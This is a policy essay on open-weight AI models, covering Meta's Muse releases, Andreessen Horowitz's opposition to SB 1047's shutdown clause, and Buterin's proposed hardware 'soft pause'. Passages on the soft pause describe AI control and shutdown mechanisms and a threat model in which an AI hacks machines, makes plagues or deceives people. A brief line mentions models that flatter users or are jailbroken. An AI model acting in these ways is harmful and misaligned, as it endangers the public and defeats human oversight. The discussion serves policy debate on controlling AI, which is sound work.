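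Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its new family of models, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meta partly returned to openness on the day the August essay appeared. According to Hugging Face (2026), it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, that day under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use and modify it freely. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta had trained Glimmer by distillation from the larger Muse Spark and also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Axios gave the timing as "coming weeks".

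Meta kept that promise after about nine weeks, publishing the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as the promised model. By then it was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 around the start of September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that model's weights. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed family of models that Fried (2026) describes in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* as Meta's bid to compete at the frontier.

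*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when the Muse Spark weights came out, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but intends to keep offering good open alternatives. This is close to what Zuckerberg said in 2025 and very different in tone from the 2026 essay.

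Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026), who follows open models closely, finds the licence restrictive. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone must accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious breaches.

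Meta's commercial interest helps explain this record. In 2024, as Nolan reports, Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for closed developers, because Meta did not rely on selling access to models. Meta could gain influence over other developers by giving away something its rivals needed to sell. It has since begun selling access too. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a paid service with a second, much cheaper tier for customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. Meta also has enormous costs to recover. In *Muse Wonder*, a conversation published by Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models. Newton adds that the essay's policy proposals closely match Meta's interests, particularly the defence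 of distillation, which would let Meta learn from the models of stronger competitors. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they suggest that Meta will publish weights when that helps it against rivals and keep them when it has a leading model to sell. The releases of October 2026 fit that pattern.

### Access without possession

A free hosted service brings AI to most people better than published weights do. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's setup for running it at home uses two Apple Mac Studio computers with a terabyte of memory between them, which few households have. Glimmer runs on a personal computer but is far smaller. Most of the billions of people Zuckerberg wants to reach will use AI on a phone connected to somebody else's servers, and free access of this kind is Meta's main commitment in the essay. Meta also promises to resume releasing "some"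 models as open source.

The difference between using a model and possessing it also affects whether Meta is being consistent. Kitson contrasts the decision to keep Muse Wonder closed with Zuckerberg's suggestion, on the *Sources* podcast, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Selling access to Muse Wonder is consistent with the essay if keeping a model for oneself means refusing to let the public use it, but if it means holding on to the weights, Meta is doing what Zuckerberg warns against. The first reading makes better sense of what Meta does, but it makes the essay an argument against restricted releases such as Mythos rather than against kill switches, because a hosted model can be available to everyone and still have a kill switch.

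Some critics who share Zuckerberg's aim think access is not enough. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues that "access is not power" because an agent from a huge platform does not give its user personal control over AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, made a similar objection the day the essay appeared. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. Everyone could have an equally good agent while one company set the terms for all of them.

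Suppose that a woman is suing Meta and her superintelligent lawyer, to use Zuckerberg's example, runs on Meta's servers. Meta could close her account, alter the model, or reserve a stronger one for its own defence. The private mode Zuckerberg promises, in which even Meta could not see a user's information, would keep her legal strategy secret but would not stop Meta from cutting her off. If she had the model's weights on a machine she controlled, she could keep using her lawyer whatever Meta did. She could also retrain it to suit her own values, which fits Zuckerberg's point about conflicting values better than any hosted service could.

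She might not need the weights, though, because she could use an AI lawyer that runs on a competitor's servers. Zuckerberg wants several frontier labs whose models have different values and can check one another, and hosted models could meet that condition. Competition would fail to protect her only if all the suppliers refused her at once or one government could order them all to. The letter of 12 June named two models from one company, so Anthropic's customers could turn to other suppliers. But having many American suppliers would not protect a European from an order that covered all of them. Zuckerberg's premises support releasing weights that nobody can recall only if a cutoff by all suppliers is likely enough, and harmful enough, to justify giving up the power to withdraw a dangerous model. The essay contains no estimate of either risk.

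Published weights also protect some people who never download them. Meta lists seven companies and platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, including Groq, Nebius and Together AI, so a customer whom one host turns away can get the same model from another. That is an advantage over a model with a single host, and the customer needs no special hardware. But the woman suing Meta would still have the weaker AI lawyer, since Meta could run Muse Wonder against her. Lambert also places Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

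## Andreessen Horowitz's case against mandated shutdown

While Zuckerberg's essay was about who should have powerful AI, Andreessen Horowitz has concentrated on what the law may require of its developers. In 2024 the venture-capital firm opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have a kill switch. Legislators rewrote the shutdown clause several times during the debate, so readers can check each side's claims against the text.

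In a letter to the bill's author, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms, including some open-source developers. Anything that made it riskier to publish weights, or to build a company on weights published by others, would hurt some of those investments.

### Regulating use instead of development

The firm's position goes back to "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay by its co-founder, Marc Andreessen. Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which was supported by Baptists who thought alcohol wicked and by bootleggers who made money from the ban. He argued that the bootleggers in AI are company bosses who would profit if rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He discussed the essay that month in a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen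 and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), which also covered why the free market should decide AI's future.

The firm's current, more specific view appears in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, where Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that governments should regulate harmful use and leave open-source development alone. (Jai Ramaswamy is the firm's chief legal officer.) They want the law to pursue people who use a model to hurt others, and not to hold the developer of an open model liable for what others do with it. They note that one organisation may train an open model, a second run it on its hardware, a third turn it into a service and a fourth sell a product built on that service. They argue that the company selling the product is usually responsible when a customer is harmed, and that the original developer may know nothing about it.

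This works well for many ordinary harms. If a bank uses an open model to reject loan applicants illegally, a regulator can find the bank and fine it, which helps deter other banks. It works much less well for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In its 2024 letter, the firm notes that building such weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks are already federal crimes. But those laws work mainly by deterrence, and some attackers don't expect to be caught or don't care.

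Ramaswamy and Perault also say that legal duties should fall on those who commercialise and deploy AI systems and can reduce the harm. That is often the developer when the model is hosted, but the person deploying a downloaded model may be the attacker. The only other party who could then have prevented the attack is the developer, before it published the weights, and the firm's principle would leave the decision to publish unregulated.

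The firm's second argument is Andreessen's point about bootleggers. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and certify their compliance. In the 2024 letter, the firm objects that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to do this, while a start-up has to pay outside counsel with money it needs for computing power. This is a familiar effect of regulation, and the bill's drafters tried to avoid it by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train.

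Most of the companies the bill would have covered didn't act as though it would protect them. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, and that Anthropic gave it measured support after asking for amendments. This counts against the argument but doesn't refute it, because a large company might fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts smaller rivals more.

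The third argument is that open models let new competitors enter the market, so existing sellers have to take account of them. A start-up can build on published weights without raising the money to train its own model. Ramaswamy and Perault cite economic research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion.

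Andreessen Horowitz adds that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. It partly blames American policymakers, saying their talk of restrictions probably discouraged developers from publishing model weights. This is possible but hard to show, because the restrictions it describes never became law. Meta, for example, had its own commercial and security reasons for withholding weights.

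### Four versions of the shutdown clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which by June meant models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to a committee analysis that month, the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used for any then existing model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", and most of the argument was about what that term covered.

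| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it reach copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on computers held by "a person" | Yes, on a literal reading |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster | Only on such clusters, and not under standard open licences |
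| 20 June 2024 | Training; "a covered model"; derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Disputed |
| Late August 2024, as passed | Training; covered models and derivatives, if "controlled by a developer" | No |

The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "person" to include any individual, company or non-governmental group. Read literally, the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies of their models on strangers' laptops, but no developer can do this with an open-weight model. A developer was exempt if it determined that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. If it couldn't honestly determine that, it could comply only by not publishing the weights.

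By 5 June the California Legislature had narrowed the clause to computers held by the original developer or by a cluster operator. It had also excluded models supplied under a licence that the licensor grants without discretion or separate negotiation, in effect an open-source licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the model. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was too hard to interpret.

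The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed a simpler definition of shutdown. The committee told the open-source community that the models it downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch", explaining that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself. But the new definition listed "a covered model" with no mention of whose model it was, and the developer's control appeared only in the next item, on derivatives.

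The version the California Legislature passed at the end of August defined full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model and shutting down "a covered model controlled by a developer" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". This version required a developer that had published its weights to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies controlled by others.

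### The letter of 2 August 2024

Andreessen Horowitz had already published an open letter saying that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (Fortune, 2024). On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to the firm and to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the phrase "kill switch" evocative but misleading, and wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. He believed the bill had never required anything else, and said a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

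His intention may well have stayed the same, but the April text is hard to reconcile with his account of it. The June amendment wasn't entirely clear either, which was the firm's first point when it answered him on 2 August. The firm wrote that the condition of developer control applied only to derivatives, so the shutdown duty applied to every covered model "whether in the control of the developer or not".

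The bill's definitions count against that reading, because they classed an unmodified copy of a covered model, such as a downloaded file, as a derivative. A court would therefore probably have held that the duty ended at the developer's own machines. But a company deciding whether to publish a model that had cost $100 million would not want to rely on a merely probable ruling. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is generally critical of the bill's opponents, found this complaint "more ambiguous" than their others and agreed that the wording could have caused confusion. The legislature clarified the disputed line within the month by adding "controlled by a developer".

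The firm's second objection was to the timing. The bill required developers to have the shutdown capability before they began training. The firm argued that they could not practically know at that point whether the finished model would be covered, so every developer would have to install a kill switch to be safe. The legislature kept this timing in the final bill.

The objection is weak because the thresholds were based on computing power and cost, which a developer has to budget for in advance, and not on what the finished model could do. The bill let the developer reasonably estimate the cost itself at the start of training. Someone planning a $5 million training run would know that the duty didn't apply. The firm also claimed that early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many of them had raised that much from investors. A start-up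 can spread that money over several models and a payroll.

The firm's third objection, on security, was that kill switches "can be exploited by bad actors as easily as regulators", and it compared them to backdoors in encryption. A backdoor creates a way into a system that would otherwise not have one, whereas an intruder with an operator's privileges could already turn off a hosted model, whatever the law required. The bill also obliged developers to protect covered models against unauthorised access.

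The comparison fits a downloadable model much better. A developer that wanted to switch off other people's copies would need to add a remote control to the software that runs them, and a hacker who took over that control could disable the model at every hospital or company using it. The switch also wouldn't stop a determined misuser, who could load the weights into different software. This is a strong argument against the April version of the clause, but by August 2024 the bill no longer clearly required developers to be able to switch off other people's copies, and by the end of the month it didn't require this at all.

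The firm also warned in the letter that California's attorney general could seek an order to fully shut down or delete a model, so businesses that relied on it "may suddenly lose access". Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 this way in June 2026, although the order came from the Commerce Department.

That episode also shows that a legal duty to have a switch would have changed little for hosted models. California had no such duty in 2026, and Anthropic could still turn its models off within hours because it controlled the machines. Who can order a shutdown, and on what grounds, matters more to customers, and SB 1047 would have given them more protection on this point than they had. Under the June text, the attorney general needed a court order for a full shutdown and could seek one only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill would have required developers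 to describe in detail when they would shut a model down, publish that document with redactions, and consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. Krikorian asked for something similar two years later.

### Who would build on a model that someone can switch off?

Four days after the firm's letter, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made the objection in plainer terms in an opinion article for *Fortune* (Li, 2024). She argued that programmers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared somebody might delete the programs they had downloaded and built on, and predicted that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She also thought it would discourage academics and students, who depend on open models because they have much less data and computing power than large companies.

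Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, replied that the duty did not apply to open models once they left the original developer's control (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). Brookings notes that legislators had made the June amendment before Li wrote. Her description of programs vanishing from people's computers was therefore wrong, or at best relied on the ambiguous line the firm had found.

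Li also had a commercial interest. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely identifies Andreessen Horowitz as one of its backers and complains that Li's op-ed never mentioned the company. Lovely also reports that members of Congress cited the op-ed when they came out against the bill.

Li's point about incentives is sound when applied to hosted models. A programmer who builds a product on one risks losing access if the developer, or a government that can give the developer orders, withdraws the model. The events of June 2026 showed that this risk is real. It is a good reason to build on open weights, and would have remained one if SB 1047 had become law, because downloaded copies would have kept working.

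Her worry about students could still apply indirectly. Few universities can train a large model, so their students study the ones that companies publish. If the bill had made those companies stop publishing, students would have lost that source of models even though no clause applied to them. The final shutdown clause gave companies little reason to stop, but other clauses might have. Brookings acknowledges that a jury could find a developer careless for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, because committed users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It adds that ordinary negligence law may create the same risk without the bill.

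Andreessen Horowitz seems to have come to share this view of where the problem lay. Looking back at SB 1047 in 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault object to the duties to prevent misuse and dangerous modification, and to the requirement that developers take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. They don't mention the kill switch. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, who likened the tracing rule to making a paper company monitor what its customers write.

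### The veto, SB 53 and licences that nobody can revoke

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) did not mention the shutdown clause. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

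Newsom's second complaint resembles the firm's preference for regulating use. His first runs against the firm's interests, since a law that covered small dangerous models would affect more of its investments than SB 1047 did. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said safety protocols must be adopted. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the case against mandated shutdown persuaded him.

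In 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists full shutdown among the controversial provisions that legislators left out, and notes that critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. At one stage, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but stressed that this would not require them to have that ability.

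The firm now argues against compulsory recall in more general terms. Ramaswamy and Perault warn against "bans in disguise", such as a law that would require AI providers to revoke a user's licence. They write that open-source licences are irrevocable by definition, so a developer that had to be able to revoke them could not release an open-source model.

This is the firm's most convincing argument, and it extends from licences to the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that required recall would ban publication of every model it covered, even if it never mentioned open source. Legislators who want such a ban should say so and defend it. Whether banning publication of the most dangerous models would do more good than harm is a separate question, and to answer it Ramaswamy and Perault rely heavily on a review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,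 part of the Commerce Department. Under President Biden, the agency assessed marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. It advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them. The models it could examine were much weaker than those of 2026, and its advice to keep monitoring implies that the answer may change.

### The open letter of July 2026

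On 24 July 2026, six weeks after the Fable shutdown, Andreessen Horowitz and 24 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and hosted models, and it gains customers when more organisations run models on their own hardware. The other large technology companies that signed were Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Dell Technologies. The open-model developers Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection also signed, as did Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

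The other signatories were the investors Y Combinator and Emergence Capital, the security company CrowdStrike, the defence and data company Palantir, the American Innovators Network, and Arena, Box, Mariana Minerals, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx. Anthropic declined to sign.

The signatories concede the main fact safety researchers rely on, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, partly because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and prepare for attacks. The security professionals who objected to the June order had made a similar argument. It is harder to determine whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

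Andreessen Horowitz also argues that closed models are not safe by default. Intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a country depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. These claims are true, but a developer whose weights are stolen has at least as much control over the copies as one that published them. The risk of theft is a reason to guard weights better, but it gives a developer that can guard them no reason to publish. The argument about dependence is stronger, as the Fable shutdown had just shown.

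The signatories' other safety argument relies on the history of open-source software, where many people can examine a program, find its faults and improve it. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than one they reach through a company's servers, but the comparison is weaker for repairs. People who run a web server want to fix a hole that volunteers find because it endangers them. But if the fault is that a model helps people make weapons, someone who wants a weapon has every reason to keep the faulty version.

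The letter's signers ask for fairly mild policies: more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask lawmakers not to treat distillation in general as theft. Mozilla could sign the letter without giving up its calls for enforceable regulation, because the text allows protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Such protections have the same weakness as Zuckerberg's plan to change course if harmful examples emerge, because they can stop later releases but not a model whose weights are already public.

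## Defensive acceleration: open models and a pause no single party controls

Vitalik Buterin fears concentrated power as much as Zuckerberg or Andreessen Horowitz does, and he once bought a laptop to run AI models himself. He also thinks AI might kill everyone. His programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, therefore supports open models but also goes far beyond SB 1047 by proposing a way to stop nearly all of the world's large AI machines at once.

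### Distrust of every centre

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster, market-driven technological progress. A month later, Buterin (2023) replied in *My techno-optimism* that he shared much of the enthusiasm but cared about the direction of progress as well as its speed. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit alone to pick the right technologies.

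OpenAI was then serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of the same size, or even a board of five, control a whole population. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders, but robots would not refuse them.

Buterin doesn't make an exception for friendly governments. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he suggested that people who would trust their own government with supreme power should instead imagine picking a major government at random, which might be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Many Europeans reacted similarly to the Fable shutdown.

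The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin (2025) illustrates the idea in *d/acc* with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already caught two earlier outbreaks. Pocket devices test the air for the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. For a person with an immune condition, an open-source AI assistant on their own device recommends only restaurants with clean air. The disease fades after two months because about 60% of people wear masks or stay home when their devices prompt them.

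Buterin thinks decentralization depends on defence. If attacking is easy, he argues, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. His example of the opposite case is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and has an unusually free government. By this argument, handing out powerful AI before the defences exist could lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. The only answer to this in Zuckerberg's essay is a head start for defenders.

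In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay, Buterin extended the argument to big companies, big governments and mobs. He values what each can do but fears what each does when unchecked. One remedy he favours is mandatory diffusion, or rules that force a technology to spread beyond the company that controls it. The European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging port is a mild example.

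For AI, mandatory diffusion could take several forms. A rule that let customers easily move their data and tools to a rival would leave the developer's kill switch in place but make it less harmful, while a rule that made developers publish their weights would abolish the switch. Either rule would need a government strong enough to impose it on the largest companies, and Buterin distrusts such governments too.

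Buterin has a personal stake in d/acc. He is best known for Ethereum, and he argues that cryptocurrency users and tools are a natural starting point for d/acc, so blockchains would probably have more uses if his programme were adopted.

### Where he parts from the investors

In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said that too much change had not been society's main problem over the previous 50 years. His co-founder, Ben Horowitz, is not keen on restrictions either. In the podcast conversation *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues discuss what happened when Horowitz told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics.

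Buterin agrees that delay does harm, but he describes AI as a new type of mind that might overtake ours, which makes its arrival more comparable to that of humans among other apes than to that of the printing press. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 8% or 9%, down from about 10% a year earlier. He lowered it partly because AI progress had seemed slower than people expected, a reason that has since become less convincing.

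He also doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance, which Zuckerberg's argument requires. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, he told Wiblin, a developer with twice its rival's capability stays twice as capable. If growth speeds up as AI gets better at improving itself, the gap widens. Suppose, for example, that each AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, and that one AI starts 10% ahead. By the time the follower has improved tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable. Nobody knows whether real progress follows such a curve, but if it does, an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier would soon be too weak to act as a check on frontier models.

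Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is also very sceptical of arguments that rely on several rival centres of power, because information markets so often end with one winner (*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, 2023).

Buterin also differs from the investors on law. He disagreed that SB 1047 threatened open source, since the bill's cost threshold was so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below it. He later argued that a rule based on training costs of $100 million was already out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, for a reported $6 million.

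He prefers liability, which doesn't depend on guessing what the next model will cost. Like Ramaswamy and Perault, he would start with the user, who decides what to do with the model, but he accepts, as they do not, that user liability may not be enough. A user can be anonymous, or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so somebody with money and influence over the model's safety needs a reason to be careful. He finds it reasonable to hold deployers and developers liable too. He would also extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do serious damage, which would push hospitals and power companies to secure their computers.

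Buterin's general principle is a "tax" on control: developers may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use some of it for public purposes. This favors developers who publish weights, which makes sense for a model that checks spreadsheets. But if a model could help somebody build a weapon, the rule would reward its developer for giving up the power to stop it. Buterin replies that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway. That has mostly been right so far, and Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed fits it. But companies choose whether to close their models, and his rule would give them a reason to publish the weights instead.

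### How the soft pause would work

Buterin recognises that openness gives up a usable kill switch. When Wiblin asked him for the case for centralised AI, he began by saying that somebody would be able to press one if the time came. Buterin later designed a substitute, which he would support only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years if nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe.

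The cryptographic version relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into every industrial-scale AI machine they produce. The machine runs only while that chip has current permission.
2. Each week, three major international bodies decide whether to sign the permission. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
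3. The signatures are the same for every machine, whoever owns it and wherever it is. Machines could also demand proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, so that nobody could slip them privately to a favoured few.
4. Each machine goes online and collects the signatures. If it finds all three, it can keep running for another week.
5. If a signature is missing, every machine stops when its current permission runs out.

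This design is attractive mainly because nobody can use it for selective punishment. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 named two models from one company, but the three signatories could not switch off Anthropic and spare OpenAI, or cut off France and spare the United States. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. A technical lock would make exempting them harder, and he suggests random inspections to check that nobody has built machines without it.

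For the same reason, the soft pause is useless against ordinary problems. Nobody would stop the world's data centres because one model flattered its users or had a jailbreak. A developer's switch can deal with those problems in an evening, so the soft pause would not make it redundant.

It would also be slow to work in an emergency. A machine that has just collected its signatures can run for another week, which is a long time in the fast-paced battle between people and a runaway AI that Buterin imagines. Installing the system would take far longer. The lock would go into new hardware, so machines already in use would lack it unless their owners refitted them. To allow a 90% cut in the world's computing power, locked machines would have to supply 90% of the total. If the total doubled every year, every new machine had the lock and nobody retired an old one, reaching 90% would take a little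 over three years, and reaching 99% between six and seven.

### Who would hold the keys

Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or explain who would appoint their leaders. This matters because a machine needs signatures from all three to keep running. No single body can keep the machines running, but any one of them can trigger the soft pause by refusing to sign. An intruder who destroyed one body's key could do the same until somebody replaced it. In either case, the pause would stop all the machines, since no single party can direct it at particular ones.

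If only two of the three signatures were required, no single body could start a pause by refusing to sign. But two bodies that had come under the influence of an AI company or a government could then keep everything running over the third's objection. Buterin presumably chose unanimity because he worries more about a pause that fails to happen than about one that happens by mistake. A hospital that depends on a hosted model might worry more about a mistaken pause. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic's customers could turn to another supplier, but in a soft pause nearly all suppliers would go down together.

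A pause that treated every machine equally would still hurt some countries more than others. A country with few data centres would lose little and might gain time to catch up, so a signatory under its influence could threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions. Buterin's design offers some protection, because a body that abused its power would do so in public and anger nearly everybody at once. It is hard to say whether that would be enough without knowing which bodies would be signatories.

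In the 2024 interview, Wiblin asked whether anyone could design an authority that people who distrust governments might accept. Buterin called the question challenging and had no institution to suggest. But he said that people want bright lines, and he praised nuclear inspection for having intrusive powers with a very narrow purpose. The soft pause, which he published the following January, looks like an attempt to apply that lesson. It leaves the signatories only one thing to decide, though it doesn't make them trustworthy.

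A little evidence suggests that people would prefer this to handing AI to a trusted monopolist. In 2023 Buterin ran nine polls on social media, asking whether respondents would rather have one organisation get advanced AI ten years before everybody else or have AI delayed by ten years for everyone. The delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen cautions that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency network are unusually likely to distrust central authority. The polls also didn't ask about a pause that some international body could start at any time.

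### Which open models would survive a pause

Buterin reconciles open AI with a pause by treating models differently according to size. He told 80,000 Hours that regulators should explicitly exempt anything that runs on realistic consumer hardware. People who run a model locally know that it won't disappear or suddenly change, can use private data safely, and can retrain it for a particular purpose. He argued that these advantages apply only to models small enough to run at home, because hardly anyone has the machines to run or retrain bigger ones. The soft pause also exempts laptops, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the pause to them.

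This works for an individual with a laptop but not for organisations. A hospital or an engineering firm can buy an industrial server and, at present, run a large open-weight model on it offline. With Buterin's lock, the server would have to go online every week and would stop in a pause, even though the hospital had broken no rule and had the weights on its own disk. The developer still couldn't recall large open-weight models, but the signatories could stop most of the machines that run them.

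The boundary is also blurry. A wealthy enthusiast with two powerful desktop computers could keep using Muse Spark Open at home while the companies that host it were offline. A pause would greatly reduce how many copies ran and how fast anyone could train a successor, but it would not stop a dangerous model that already fitted on ordinary hardware, and more models will fit each year. Buterin accepts this limit. He calls both liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

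His line also weakens the argument about power. If small models are the only ones that neither the developer nor the signatories can shut down, people who distrust central control have only small models to check it with. This matters less during a pause, because the strongest models would have stopped too, but in normal times it leaves laptop owners well behind companies with data centres.

Nielsen doubts that openness gives most people much control. He could in principle change his open-source browser, but in practice he, like nearly everyone, uses what the programmers give him. One reply is that people could ask a superintelligent AI to rewrite their software for them. Nielsen expects this to help only somewhat, because describing exactly what you want is a skill. The reply is stronger now than when he wrote in 2023, because AI has become much better at programming, but it still depends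 on having access to a good enough AI.

### What the time would be for

A pause of one or two years is worth having only if people use it to build something. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a century of complacency. He has in mind work to counter the ways an AI might take over: better computer security in case it hacks our machines, better biological defences in case it makes a plague, and better ways of judging information in case it tries to deceive us.

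The AI safety critics whose objection Buterin found most compelling don't dispute the list, but say there may not be time for it, because superintelligence could arrive within years while vaccines and secure infrastructure take decades. Buterin had raised much the same objection himself when he spoke to Wiblin, and conceded that it was fair. He answered that his own forecasts ranged from five years to 500, so it made sense to do some work for each possibility. That is a fair reason to fund defenses such as air filters, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects the short end of the range. Buterin's soft pause is a concession to them.

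Defence is also hard to fund. Nielsen describes safety as a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone and so markets supply too little of it. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin agrees that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models difficult, and admits that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He has designed schemes for funding open projects, partly through the cryptocurrency community, but these schemes would have to grow enormously to pay for the world's defences.

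Someone would still have to decide when to start the pause. Buterin told Wiblin that governments that act too early will seem to have cried wolf, and that nobody knows whether a clear warning will come before it is too late. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* against waiting for AI to reach human level, because he expects a pause to be harder by then. Installing the locks in advance would remove part of that difficulty, since the signatories would only need to stop signing. But by then the world would depend on the machines far more than it does now, and the signatories would face immense pressure to keep signing.

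Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk has reason to oppose a pause, because the most likely ways of carrying it out would set safety back badly. He is criticizing the general campaign for a pause, not Buterin's design, which tries to avoid some familiar faults, such as military exemptions. But a legislature could easily remove those safeguards while keeping the name.

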